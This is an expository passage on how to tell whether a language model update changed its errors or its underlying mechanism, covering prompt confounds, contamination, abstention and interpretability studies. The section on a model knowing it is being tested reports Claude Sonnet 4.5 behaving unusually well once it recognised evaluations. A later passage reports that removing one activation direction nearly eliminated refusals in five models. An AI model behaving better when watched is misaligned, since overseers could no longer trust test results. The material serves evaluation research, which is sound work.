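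A model can also fail at a task it has the competence to do. Language models have often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a model may receive the word as three tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They compare this to a limit of perception more than of thought. The answer format can also cause errors. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Large Language Models* that a model without instruction tuning may be unable to reply in the form a test requires, yet still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

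A test may also require a skill other than the one it is meant to measure. Suppose a tester asks a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English. The answer depends on the model's grammar, but also on its ability to compare two sentences and reply with the right label. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which researchers instead compared the probabilities that models gave to the two sentences. The models' grammar often appeared better when measured this way.

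Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers apply the distinction to a language model's successes, by looking for a shortcut, but tend to conclude from its failures that it lacks the ability. A competent model may fail because the task makes extra demands, because it has too little computation available, or because one internal process interferes with another. In small networks trained on a form of addition, for example, memorised answers can interfere with a general method that the network has already learned.

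Some linguists reject the distinction for language models. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, quote Roni Katzir's view that when these models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but can work it out with more time. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, see no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how a language model handles such sentences.

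This is too strong as a general claim about language models. Writing out steps greatly improves their answers on many tasks. Millière and Rathkopf cite a study in which models did at least as well as people even on nested sentences, once the prompt included a few examples. In the original comparison, only the people had received training and feedback.

A stronger objection is that anyone can excuse a failure by calling its cause a side issue. One example is a dispute over letter puzzles. In these puzzles, if "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", then "i j k l" should become "i j k m". Lewis and Mitchell gave people and GPT models such puzzles with a shuffled alphabet (*Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024). On the simple puzzles, people still did well, but the models' accuracy fell sharply. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked robust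 reasoning by analogy.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the errors to difficulty with counting instead. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find each letter's position, it did about as well as people. But Lewis and Mitchell had found that the models could usually name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, so they weren't simply unable to follow its order. Running code may also have supplied a missing part of the ability, in which case GPT-4 is competent only with code.

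Millière and Rathkopf favour the counting explanation. They treat a failure as a side issue if it comes from parts of the system that play no role in its normal successes. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but a tester can't apply it without knowing what the parts do, and Millière and Rathkopf say the most direct check is to look inside the model. A tester who has only the outputs can at best remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the errors go away.

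An update can also change a model's performance much more than its competence. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) found that instruction tuning improved models' answers to questions about language but did not significantly change a measure of competence based on their internal states.

### Prompt wording and answer format

GPT-3.5 appeared to improve at recognising primes while GPT-4 got worse. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% in March to 76.2% in June. But in March it tended to write "No" first and then reason correctly that the number was prime, and the scoring counted the "No". Part of the improvement therefore came from putting the answer after the reasoning.

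Chen and colleagues also reported that GPT-4 got worse at writing code, but they checked only whether the whole reply would run as a program. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the June version added explanatory text around its code. The code itself may have been as good as before.

The order of the options can also change a model's errors. When Lewis and Mitchell asked GPT models and people which of two stories was the better analogy for a third, which story came first strongly affected the models' choices but not people's.

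A tester can check for these effects by reading a sample of full replies, scoring the final answer wherever it appears, and extracting code before running it. The tester should also try several wordings and option orders on both versions, with and without written steps. Adding one sentence to a prompt can change a model's errors substantially, as it did for davinci-003. If the difference between versions appears under only one prompt, the tester should limit the claim to that prompt.

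### Settings and hidden instructions

Many services put a system prompt, a set of instructions from the developer or operator, before the user's question. Chen and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for both versions but left the system prompt at its default. If a provider changes the default system prompt, the errors can change even if the weights stay the same, just as longer prompts changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the car wash question.

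The amount of computation a model does can also change its errors. Millière and Rathkopf describe Huginn-0125, an experimental model that can repeat part of its internal processing before it answers. It was given a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars, and had to complete it by naming what was too big. With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. A limit on reply length can have a similar effect. In June, GPT-3.5 wrote longer reasoning about happy numbers and sometimes ran out of space before answering.

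Testers can check for other causes by explicitly setting the temperature, system prompt, length limit and reasoning effort to the same values for both versions, and by rerunning the old version on the same day as the new one. If the old version's results have changed since its first test, the cause is probably the service around the model. If a consumer app hides these settings, testers can compare only the products, not the models inside them.

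### Test items in the training data

A new version may answer more questions correctly because its training data contained them, a problem called contamination. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) looked for contamination in six models, using only the models' outputs. They had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a public test of academic knowledge, so that each question described its main subject instead of naming it. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the rewritten ones.

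In another test, researchers hid one of the wrong options in each multiple-choice question, told the models which option was correct, and asked them to write the hidden one. The models reproduced its exact text 14% of the time on average. Someone who knew the subject but had never seen the question would find this hard, though some wrong options are easy to guess.

Reddy and Karmakar's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation, is much less convincing. It includes questions where a model filled in one missing word, which a reader can often do from context. It also includes strange results for DeepSeek-R1, which got only 29% of the original four-option questions right and never reproduced a hidden option or word exactly. Reddy and Karmakar attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but the software may have failed to find the answers in R1's long replies.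 Without R1, the average fall in accuracy on rewritten questions is still about eight points.

That fall may not come from memorisation alone, because the rewritten questions may have been harder or less clear. GPT-4o, which wrote them, was the only model that did not lose accuracy on them. Comparing two versions helps because both answer the same rewritten questions. Suppose the old version gets 60% of the originals and 55% of the rewritten questions right. A new version that gets 75% and 70% has probably improved, while one that gets 75% and 56% was probably trained on the originals. Questions written after both versions finished training are an even better test.

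### Answering where the old version declined

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou et al., 2024) sorted answers from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The early models often avoided questions. Larger models with more training to follow instructions did so far less often, but many of the answers they gave instead were plausible and wrong.

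Some newer models have moved the other way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model made about a third as many errors but also answered slightly fewer questions correctly. The table suggests that it made fewer errors because it answered "I don't know" more often, not because it had much more knowledge. A tester who looked only at the wrong answers could miss this difference. Still, it is useful for a model to recognize when it doesn't know the answer.

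Testers should count declined answers separately and check whether the new version's wrong answers are to questions the old version declined. They can also tell both versions to give a best guess on every question. If the two then make similar errors, the update mainly changed which questions the model answers.

### Knowing that it is a test

All these checks rely on a model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere. Anthropic's September 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives a reason to doubt this. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better than earlier Claude models in tests for harmful or deceptive behaviour, but it also recognised many of the scenarios as tests, sometimes said so, and generally behaved unusually well after recognising one.

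The usual checks, such as rewording the questions, writing new ones and matching the settings, don't help much when a model can recognise that it is being tested. If the new version recognises every test, its improvement will look consistent across them. A tester can compare artificial scenarios with more realistic ones, or set aside replies in which the model mentions being tested. Neither method is enough, because a model may recognise a realistic test and may not say so.

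Anthropic's researchers therefore identified representations inside Sonnet 4.5 related to the idea that a situation was a test or was fake, and suppressed them while the model worked. In some cases, the model then behaved worse, so recognising the tests had probably contributed to its good results. Anthropic judged the effect too small to overturn its conclusion that the model had improved. The experiment is better evidence than the test scores alone, though suppressing a representation may also disturb other things the model uses it for.

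### An order for the checks

Before concluding that a new version works by a different mechanism, a tester can rule out the other causes in this order. The early checks take little effort, and a fault they would have caught can invalidate all the later checks.

1. Read full replies from both versions, and correct any scoring that depends on where or how the answer appears.
2. Fix the settings and system prompt, and rerun the old version alongside the new one, several times each, to measure the noise.
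3. Count declined answers separately, and look for a default answer by scoring each correct response, such as "prime" and "composite", on its own.
4. Repeat the comparison with other wordings and option orders, with and without written steps.
5. Use rewritten or new questions to test for contamination.
6. Compare the types of error on items that both versions get wrong, to avoid the selection trap.
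7. Consider whether either version could tell that it was being tested. This check comes last because outputs can raise the suspicion but rarely remove it, so it may require access to the model's internals.

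## Can different mechanisms produce the same errors, and does looking inside settle it?

If a change in errors remains after all these checks, the new version responds differently from the old one. Whether we can tell if it also computes its answers differently depends on how many mechanisms could have produced each version's errors. If only one could, we can identify it from the errors. If many could, we can't tell from new errors which mechanism the new version uses, or conclude from unchanged errors that the mechanism is the same.

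### Machines that no experiment can tell apart

The mathematician Edward Moore studied an early form of this problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step, a machine receives an input and moves to a new state, and its output depends on its current state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and record the outputs but can't open the machine.

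Some machines with different internal states give the same outputs for every series of inputs. Suppose one machine has two states and switches between them whenever it receives a 1, so its output shows whether it has received an odd or even number of 1s. Another counts the 1s in a cycle (0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0) and outputs "odd" at 1 and 3. The second machine keeps a finer count, but comparing their inputs and outputs can't reveal this. If both also failed to register the same inputs, they would make the same errors.

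Moore proved that for any finite experiment on a machine, there is another machine that would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell the two apart. With enough extra states, the other machine can match the first until the experiment ends and then behave differently. Similarly, two model versions that make the same errors on 10,000 questions might differ on the next one.

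An experimenter who knows the maximum number of states the machine could have can do better. If the machine can also get from any state to any other, a long enough experiment will identify the simplest machine with that behaviour. In the example, that would be the two-state machine, even if the box contained the one that counts to four. For a language model, any realistic limit on the number of states would be far too large for such an experiment.

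### The dispute over mental images

Psychologists in the 1970s had a similar problem when they argued about how mental images are stored. Some thought a mental image of the letter R is stored in a form like a picture. Others thought it is stored as propositions, abstract statements about, for example, the letter's lines and the angles between them. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that people's behaviour alone could not settle the matter.

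His proof divides a theory into three steps. An encoding step E turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, T transforms that representation, and a decoding step D turns the result into a response. The response is therefore D(T(E(S))). Suppose that a function f translates every picture into propositions, and that f<sup>−1</sup> translates them back without losing anything. A rival theory can then use these steps:

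- E′(S) = f(E(S))
- T′(x) = f(T(f<sup>−1</sup>(x)))
- D′(x) = D(f<sup>−1</sup>(x))

When we combine the steps, an f<sup>−1</sup> cancels each f, so D′(T′(E′(S))) equals D(T(E(S))). The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus, including every wrong response.

Anderson applied this to an experiment in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind might store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turn the grid in small steps until it is upright, and compare it with a stored letter. In a propositional theory, the mind stores statements about the letter, including one that gives its angle, and changes that angle in small steps. Both theories need the same number of steps for the same tilt, so they predict the same reaction times if a step takes equally long in each.

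Anderson defended letting the rival theory copy the first one's predictions. He argued that a prediction comes from a representation and a process together, so its success isn't evidence for the representation alone. He accepted that a theory would be less plausible if it worked only by translating back and forth at every step, but said that in practice a simpler process had always turned up, as it did for the tilted letters.

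Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem didn't support Anderson's conclusions. One assumption he rejected was that a reversible translation always connects the two theories' internal states. Suppose one model stores letters on a grid too coarse to show a small gap in a loop, while another stores the statement that the loop is open. No function can translate the grid into the statement, because the grid doesn't record the gap. The models will make different errors on letters with small gaps. Hayes-Roth argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

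The two arguments are partly compatible. If theorists can change the process whenever the data require it, behaviour can't rule out a representation. But if they specify both in advance, data can refute the model along with all its equivalents, as Anderson agreed. Similarly, the claim that a new language model "now reasons step by step" becomes testable once someone says how often a step should fail and what happens to the answer when it does.

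Timing can provide further evidence. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* considers rival programs that produce the same behaviour, and argues that the evidence for one of them has to be indirect and concern the states between input and output. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought the main evidence of this kind was relative complexity, meaning how much more work one input takes than another. For example, a basic version of quicksort is slow on lists already in order, while mergesort isn't. The number of tokens o1 used on rare and common tasks is similar evidence. But the tilted letters show that two theories can also agree on timing.

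### One network with two opposite impairments

Neuropsychologists have long inferred mechanisms from the errors people make after brain damage. If one patient reads concrete words such as "chair" much better than abstract words such as "truth", the abstract words may just be harder. But if another patient shows the opposite pattern, difficulty alone can't explain both. Researchers call this a double dissociation, and have often concluded from it that the two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain.

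David Plaut questioned this inference in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995). He examined an artificial neural network that mapped written words to their meanings, and then meanings to pronunciations. The network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words, but damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more than concrete ones, and severe damage to another set had the opposite effect.

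The network represented concrete words with more features of meaning than abstract ones. When it got a concrete word's meaning partly wrong, it could therefore more easily use the correct features to fill in the rest. Damage that removed the connections making these corrections impaired concrete words more than abstract ones. The network was therefore specialised in a way, but it didn't have one part for concrete words and another for abstract words.

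Plaut also found that equally large lesions in the same place could have different effects, depending on which connections they happened to remove. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from a single patient, or similarly from a single update of a model.

Cacioli's results for physics and law resemble a double dissociation, because Llama and Qwen changed in opposite directions. This suggests that the updates didn't just make all questions easier or harder. But it doesn't show that either model has separate mechanisms for physics and law, or that an update replaced one of them.

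### How much evidence a claim about mechanism needs

Moore, Anderson and Plaut each show that behaviour can fail to identify the mechanism, but not how close a tester is to identifying it. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive the minimum number of trials needed for any given claim. A trial might involve asking a model a question, or changing its internal activations and recording its answer.

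To apply their result, a tester first states a claim, such as "two components are enough to carry the answer". Some possible mechanisms would make the claim false. Each would also predict certain results in the tester's experiments, and the claim is hardest to establish against the one whose predictions are closest to what the real mechanism produces. The information distance, D*, measures how far apart the two are:

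D* = max<sub>w</sub> min<sub>θ′</sub> Σ<sub>a</sub> w<sub>a</sub> KL(P<sub>θ,a</sub> ‖ P<sub>θ′,a</sub>)

Here θ is the real mechanism, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that would make the claim false. Each a is one kind of trial, w<sub>a</sub> is the share of trials of that kind, and P gives the probability of each result. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount one trial adds to the log odds of θ over θ′. The formula assumes the tester uses the most informative mix of trials.

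Suppose the tester accepts a risk α of asserting a false claim. He and colleagues prove that any procedure sure to assert the claim when it is true needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the minimum is 3.00/0.01, or about 300 trials. This makes sense because each trial adds 0.01 to the log odds on average, and odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a log of about 3.

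If D* is zero, a tester who keeps the risk of a false claim at 5% will assert a true claim at most 5% of the time, no matter how many trials they run.

#### Two networks with the same behaviour

He and his colleagues built two small, noisy networks for which D* is exactly zero when a tester sees only the input and output. Each network has four units that can be on or off. The input sets one unit, and the tester reads the output two steps later.

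In the recurrent network, every unit reads the other three and computes whether an odd number of them are on. The three units that feed the output all use the input in their calculations. Each of the other starting values enters two of those calculations and cancels out, so without noise the output would equal the input. In the second network, the units form a chain, and the input passes from one unit to the next. The published noise levels for the two networks imply that the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both.

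The internal organisation of the two systems is nevertheless very different. The researchers measure it with integrated information, which one disputed theory identifies with consciousness. The value is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. The example doesn't depend on that theory being right, because it only concerns whether a tester could learn the value from outside.

When the recurrent network is the true one and the tester can also record one unit between input and output, about 17 trials are enough to reach expected odds of 20 to 1 in its favour. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials. The two networks match only at the chosen delay, so other measurements could also tell them apart. But He and colleagues prove that for any recurrent network and any delay, some network without loops gives the same outputs at that delay.

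### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

Those networks were designed to be indistinguishable, so they don't show whether ordinary training produces similar cases. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read a series of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carried this information. They used an interchange intervention, which copies the activations of a few units from a run on one input into a run on another. If the network then gives the answer that fits the copied activations, those units are enough to carry the information. When the researchers required a 90% success rate, ten of the networks needed two units, 19 needed three and one needed four.

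They did the same with six language models that shared the design of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. One was the original, and the other five were trained identically except for the random seed. The models had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once.

The six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) that could carry the answer. The original model needed three heads, while each of the other five needed two. When the researchers raised the required success rate to 95%, the five models that differed only in seed needed two or three heads.

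The threshold matters because a small change can move a network across it. If the best pair of heads succeeds 90.1% of the time in an old version and 89.9% in a new one, the size of the circuit will rise from two to at least three even though little has changed. During the second half of one language model's training, the circuit's size at the 95% threshold rose from two heads to three and then fell back to two. A tester who compared only two of its checkpoints might have reported a new mechanism.

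A different number of units also doesn't have to mean a different algorithm. Two networks could both keep track of whether the count is odd, but one could spread that information over more units. In Marr's terms, they might differ in hardware but share an algorithm. The experiment shows that equally accurate networks can have different circuits, but not that they reason differently.

Even very different designs can behave alike throughout training. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained six copies each of a transformer, a Mamba model and an RWKV model (a modern type of recurrent network). The copies had different seeds but saw the same text in the same order. At each of 73 checkpoints, the researchers recorded the probability that every model gave to tens of thousands of words in ordinary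 sentences.

All three designs went through the same phases. At first, their predictions followed how common each word was. They then resembled predictions based on the previous word, then the previous two words, and so on, while moving away from the simpler statistics. From step 80 onward, the predictions of any two of these models, even ones with different designs, had a correlation of at least 0.93.

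A checkpoint that has moved to the next phase will make different errors from the one before. All three designs make the same transition, so we can't tell from the transition alone which internal process is responsible. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity of meaning together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. These factors describe the models' behavior well, but many mechanisms could fit that description.

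The result is limited evidence that different mechanisms can produce similar behavior. The Mamba and RWKV models had fewer than 200 million weights and trained for only 4,000 steps. They may also have learned similar algorithms despite their different designs. A high correlation over many ordinary words can also hide a small group of inputs on which the models disagree sharply.

### Choosing questions on which the hypotheses disagree

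Real versions seldom behave identically, so a tester can look for such inputs. Suppose one hypothesis predicts that a new version will answer 90% of ordinary questions correctly, and a rival predicts 89%. On a few unusual questions, they predict 90% and 50%. If the first hypothesis is right, the formula gives these minimum numbers of trials for rejecting the rival at a 5% risk of error:

| Questions | Predictions | Information per trial | Minimum trials |
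|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% and 89% | 0.0005 nats | About 5,700 |
| Chosen for disagreement | 90% and 50% | 0.37 nats | About 8 |

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used this idea in *Controversial Stimuli* (2020) to compare neural networks as models of human vision. Good classifiers mostly agree with one another and with people on ordinary images of handwritten digits, so the researchers generated images that one network might classify as a 3 and another as a 7. They then asked people to judge how likely each digit was to be present.

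The network that best predicted people's judgements of digits modelled how each digit could have produced the image. For small photographs of objects, the best predictor was a network that combined classification with a model of what images look like. Networks trained only to label images did worse. The images on which the networks disagreed therefore provided evidence against some hypotheses that ordinary images couldn't separate.

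But none of the networks fully explained people's answers. A controversial stimulus can rule out only hypotheses that someone has stated, as Marr had stated his stereo algorithms, and the best remaining one may still be wrong. If a language model gave the right answer for when the bats' cave was a quarter full, that would be evidence against the subtract-one shortcut but not against a third method that nobody had considered.

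Anderson's proof also limits the search for controversial questions. If a reversible translation connects two complete theories, they predict the same answer to every question, so no controversial questions exist.

### What remains open inside a network

Looking inside a model rules out some of these rival explanations, but it can leave others. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

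Several combinations of simpler operations can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs aren't both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accepts either. The researchers wanted to know whether the standard tests for explaining a network would identify a single algorithm and a single place where the network carries it out.

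They first removed parts of the network to find smaller circuits that still gave every answer correctly, and found 85. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to every unit that fitted its activations. They found an average of 535.8 possible assignments per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for units that could represent their intermediate results. They tested each match by changing the units and checking that the output changed as the algorithm required. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total. The interventions therefore didn't narrow the explanation to one algorithm, even though interventions are usually better evidence than recordings.

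These totals overstate how many different algorithms fitted the network. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, and two circuits may differ by only one unit. The first search also shows only that each circuit could perform the task alone, not that the whole network relies on it. Still, the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing one explanation, and preferring the simplest did not narrow them to one.

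The problem grew with the size of the network. As each hidden layer went from two units to five, the median number of explanations from the first method rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the researchers trained a network to compute several functions at once, up to four, perhaps because fewer units were left over. Large language models learn a huge number of tasks, so there may be fewer rival explanations of each one. Méloux and colleagues caution that their toy networks differ greatly from language models, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales needs to show why.

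Incomplete access can also leave a question entirely open. In one of He and colleagues' four-unit networks, with just one unit unrecorded, mechanisms with integrated information anywhere from 0 to 1.13 bits could have produced exactly the same data. The maximum for any four-unit network is 1.21 bits. In a related five-unit network with two hidden units, this uncertainty remained however long the recording, but a single intervention on one of the hidden units removed it.

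Evidence from inside a model is noisy too. Researchers often use a sample of prompts to estimate how well a circuit works, then report whether the estimate passes some threshold. When He and colleagues tested claims that were false by half a percentage point, this method accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Avoiding such mistakes takes many more trials when the true rate is close to the threshold. By their formula, showing that a circuit succeeds more than 90% of the time takes at least 180 trials if its true rate is 95%, and about 5,200 if it is 91%.

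Narrow claims are easier to establish than complete explanations. A researcher can show that some pair of heads is enough by finding one that works, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions in He and colleagues' tests of larger models.

They also tested a claim about refusals in five language models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. In each model, removing one direction (a particular pattern of activation across many units) reduced refusals to 1.4% or less, and they needed no more than 200 trials to establish that the direction had a large effect. The refusal rates alone could not have shown that refusals depended on this direction. Someone comparing two versions could run the same test on both without first explaining everything else the models do.

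### Checking an explanation of errors from inside

A model's internal activations can sometimes show that it is about to make an error. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Cencerrado and colleagues recorded activations after models had read a question but before they wrote anything. The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on these activations to predict whether the answer would be correct. A probe trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, and it predicted correctness better than the models' stated confidence did. It worked less well on questions requiring mathematical reasoning.

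Such a probe shows that the activations contain information about an upcoming error, but not what causes the error. Being able to predict one version's errors also doesn't mean being able to predict which answers an update will change. Sheng and Lu couldn't reliably predict those changes even with access to internal states.

Errors in arithmetic are more closely linked to mechanism. Most language models write a sum from left to right, although carries move from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model has to predict whether the tens column will produce a carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models predict a carry from only the next column to the right.

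This rule predicts which sums models will get wrong. For 147 + 265, the tens digits add up to 10, so there must be a carry and the model can correctly start with 4. For 147 + 255, they add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. The rule ignores the units, so the model may start with 3 instead of 4. With two random numbers, the next column leaves the carry uncertain in this way 10% of the time. With three, a count of the possible digits gives 20%, because the carry from the column below can be as large as 2. The rule therefore predicts more errors when models add more numbers.

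Baeumel and colleagues found that accuracy fell where looking one column ahead wasn't enough. They also probed the models' activations, and the results supported the same limit. Together, these findings are stronger evidence than the errors alone because they test the explanation in two ways. But a probe can detect information that a model doesn't use, so an intervention would be a stricter test.

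*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) used interventions to study simpler sums. The researchers found units that responded to patterns in the numbers, such as one number falling within a certain range, and made certain answers more likely. No single unit solved the sum, but the combined effect of many usually favoured the right answer. Switching off units whose patterns matched a given sum reduced accuracy more than switching off other units.

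They also examined earlier checkpoints of one model and found that this mechanism was already the main source of its correct answers early in training. Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one would have shown a large change in the errors, even though the model had kept the same general method and added more of the clues.
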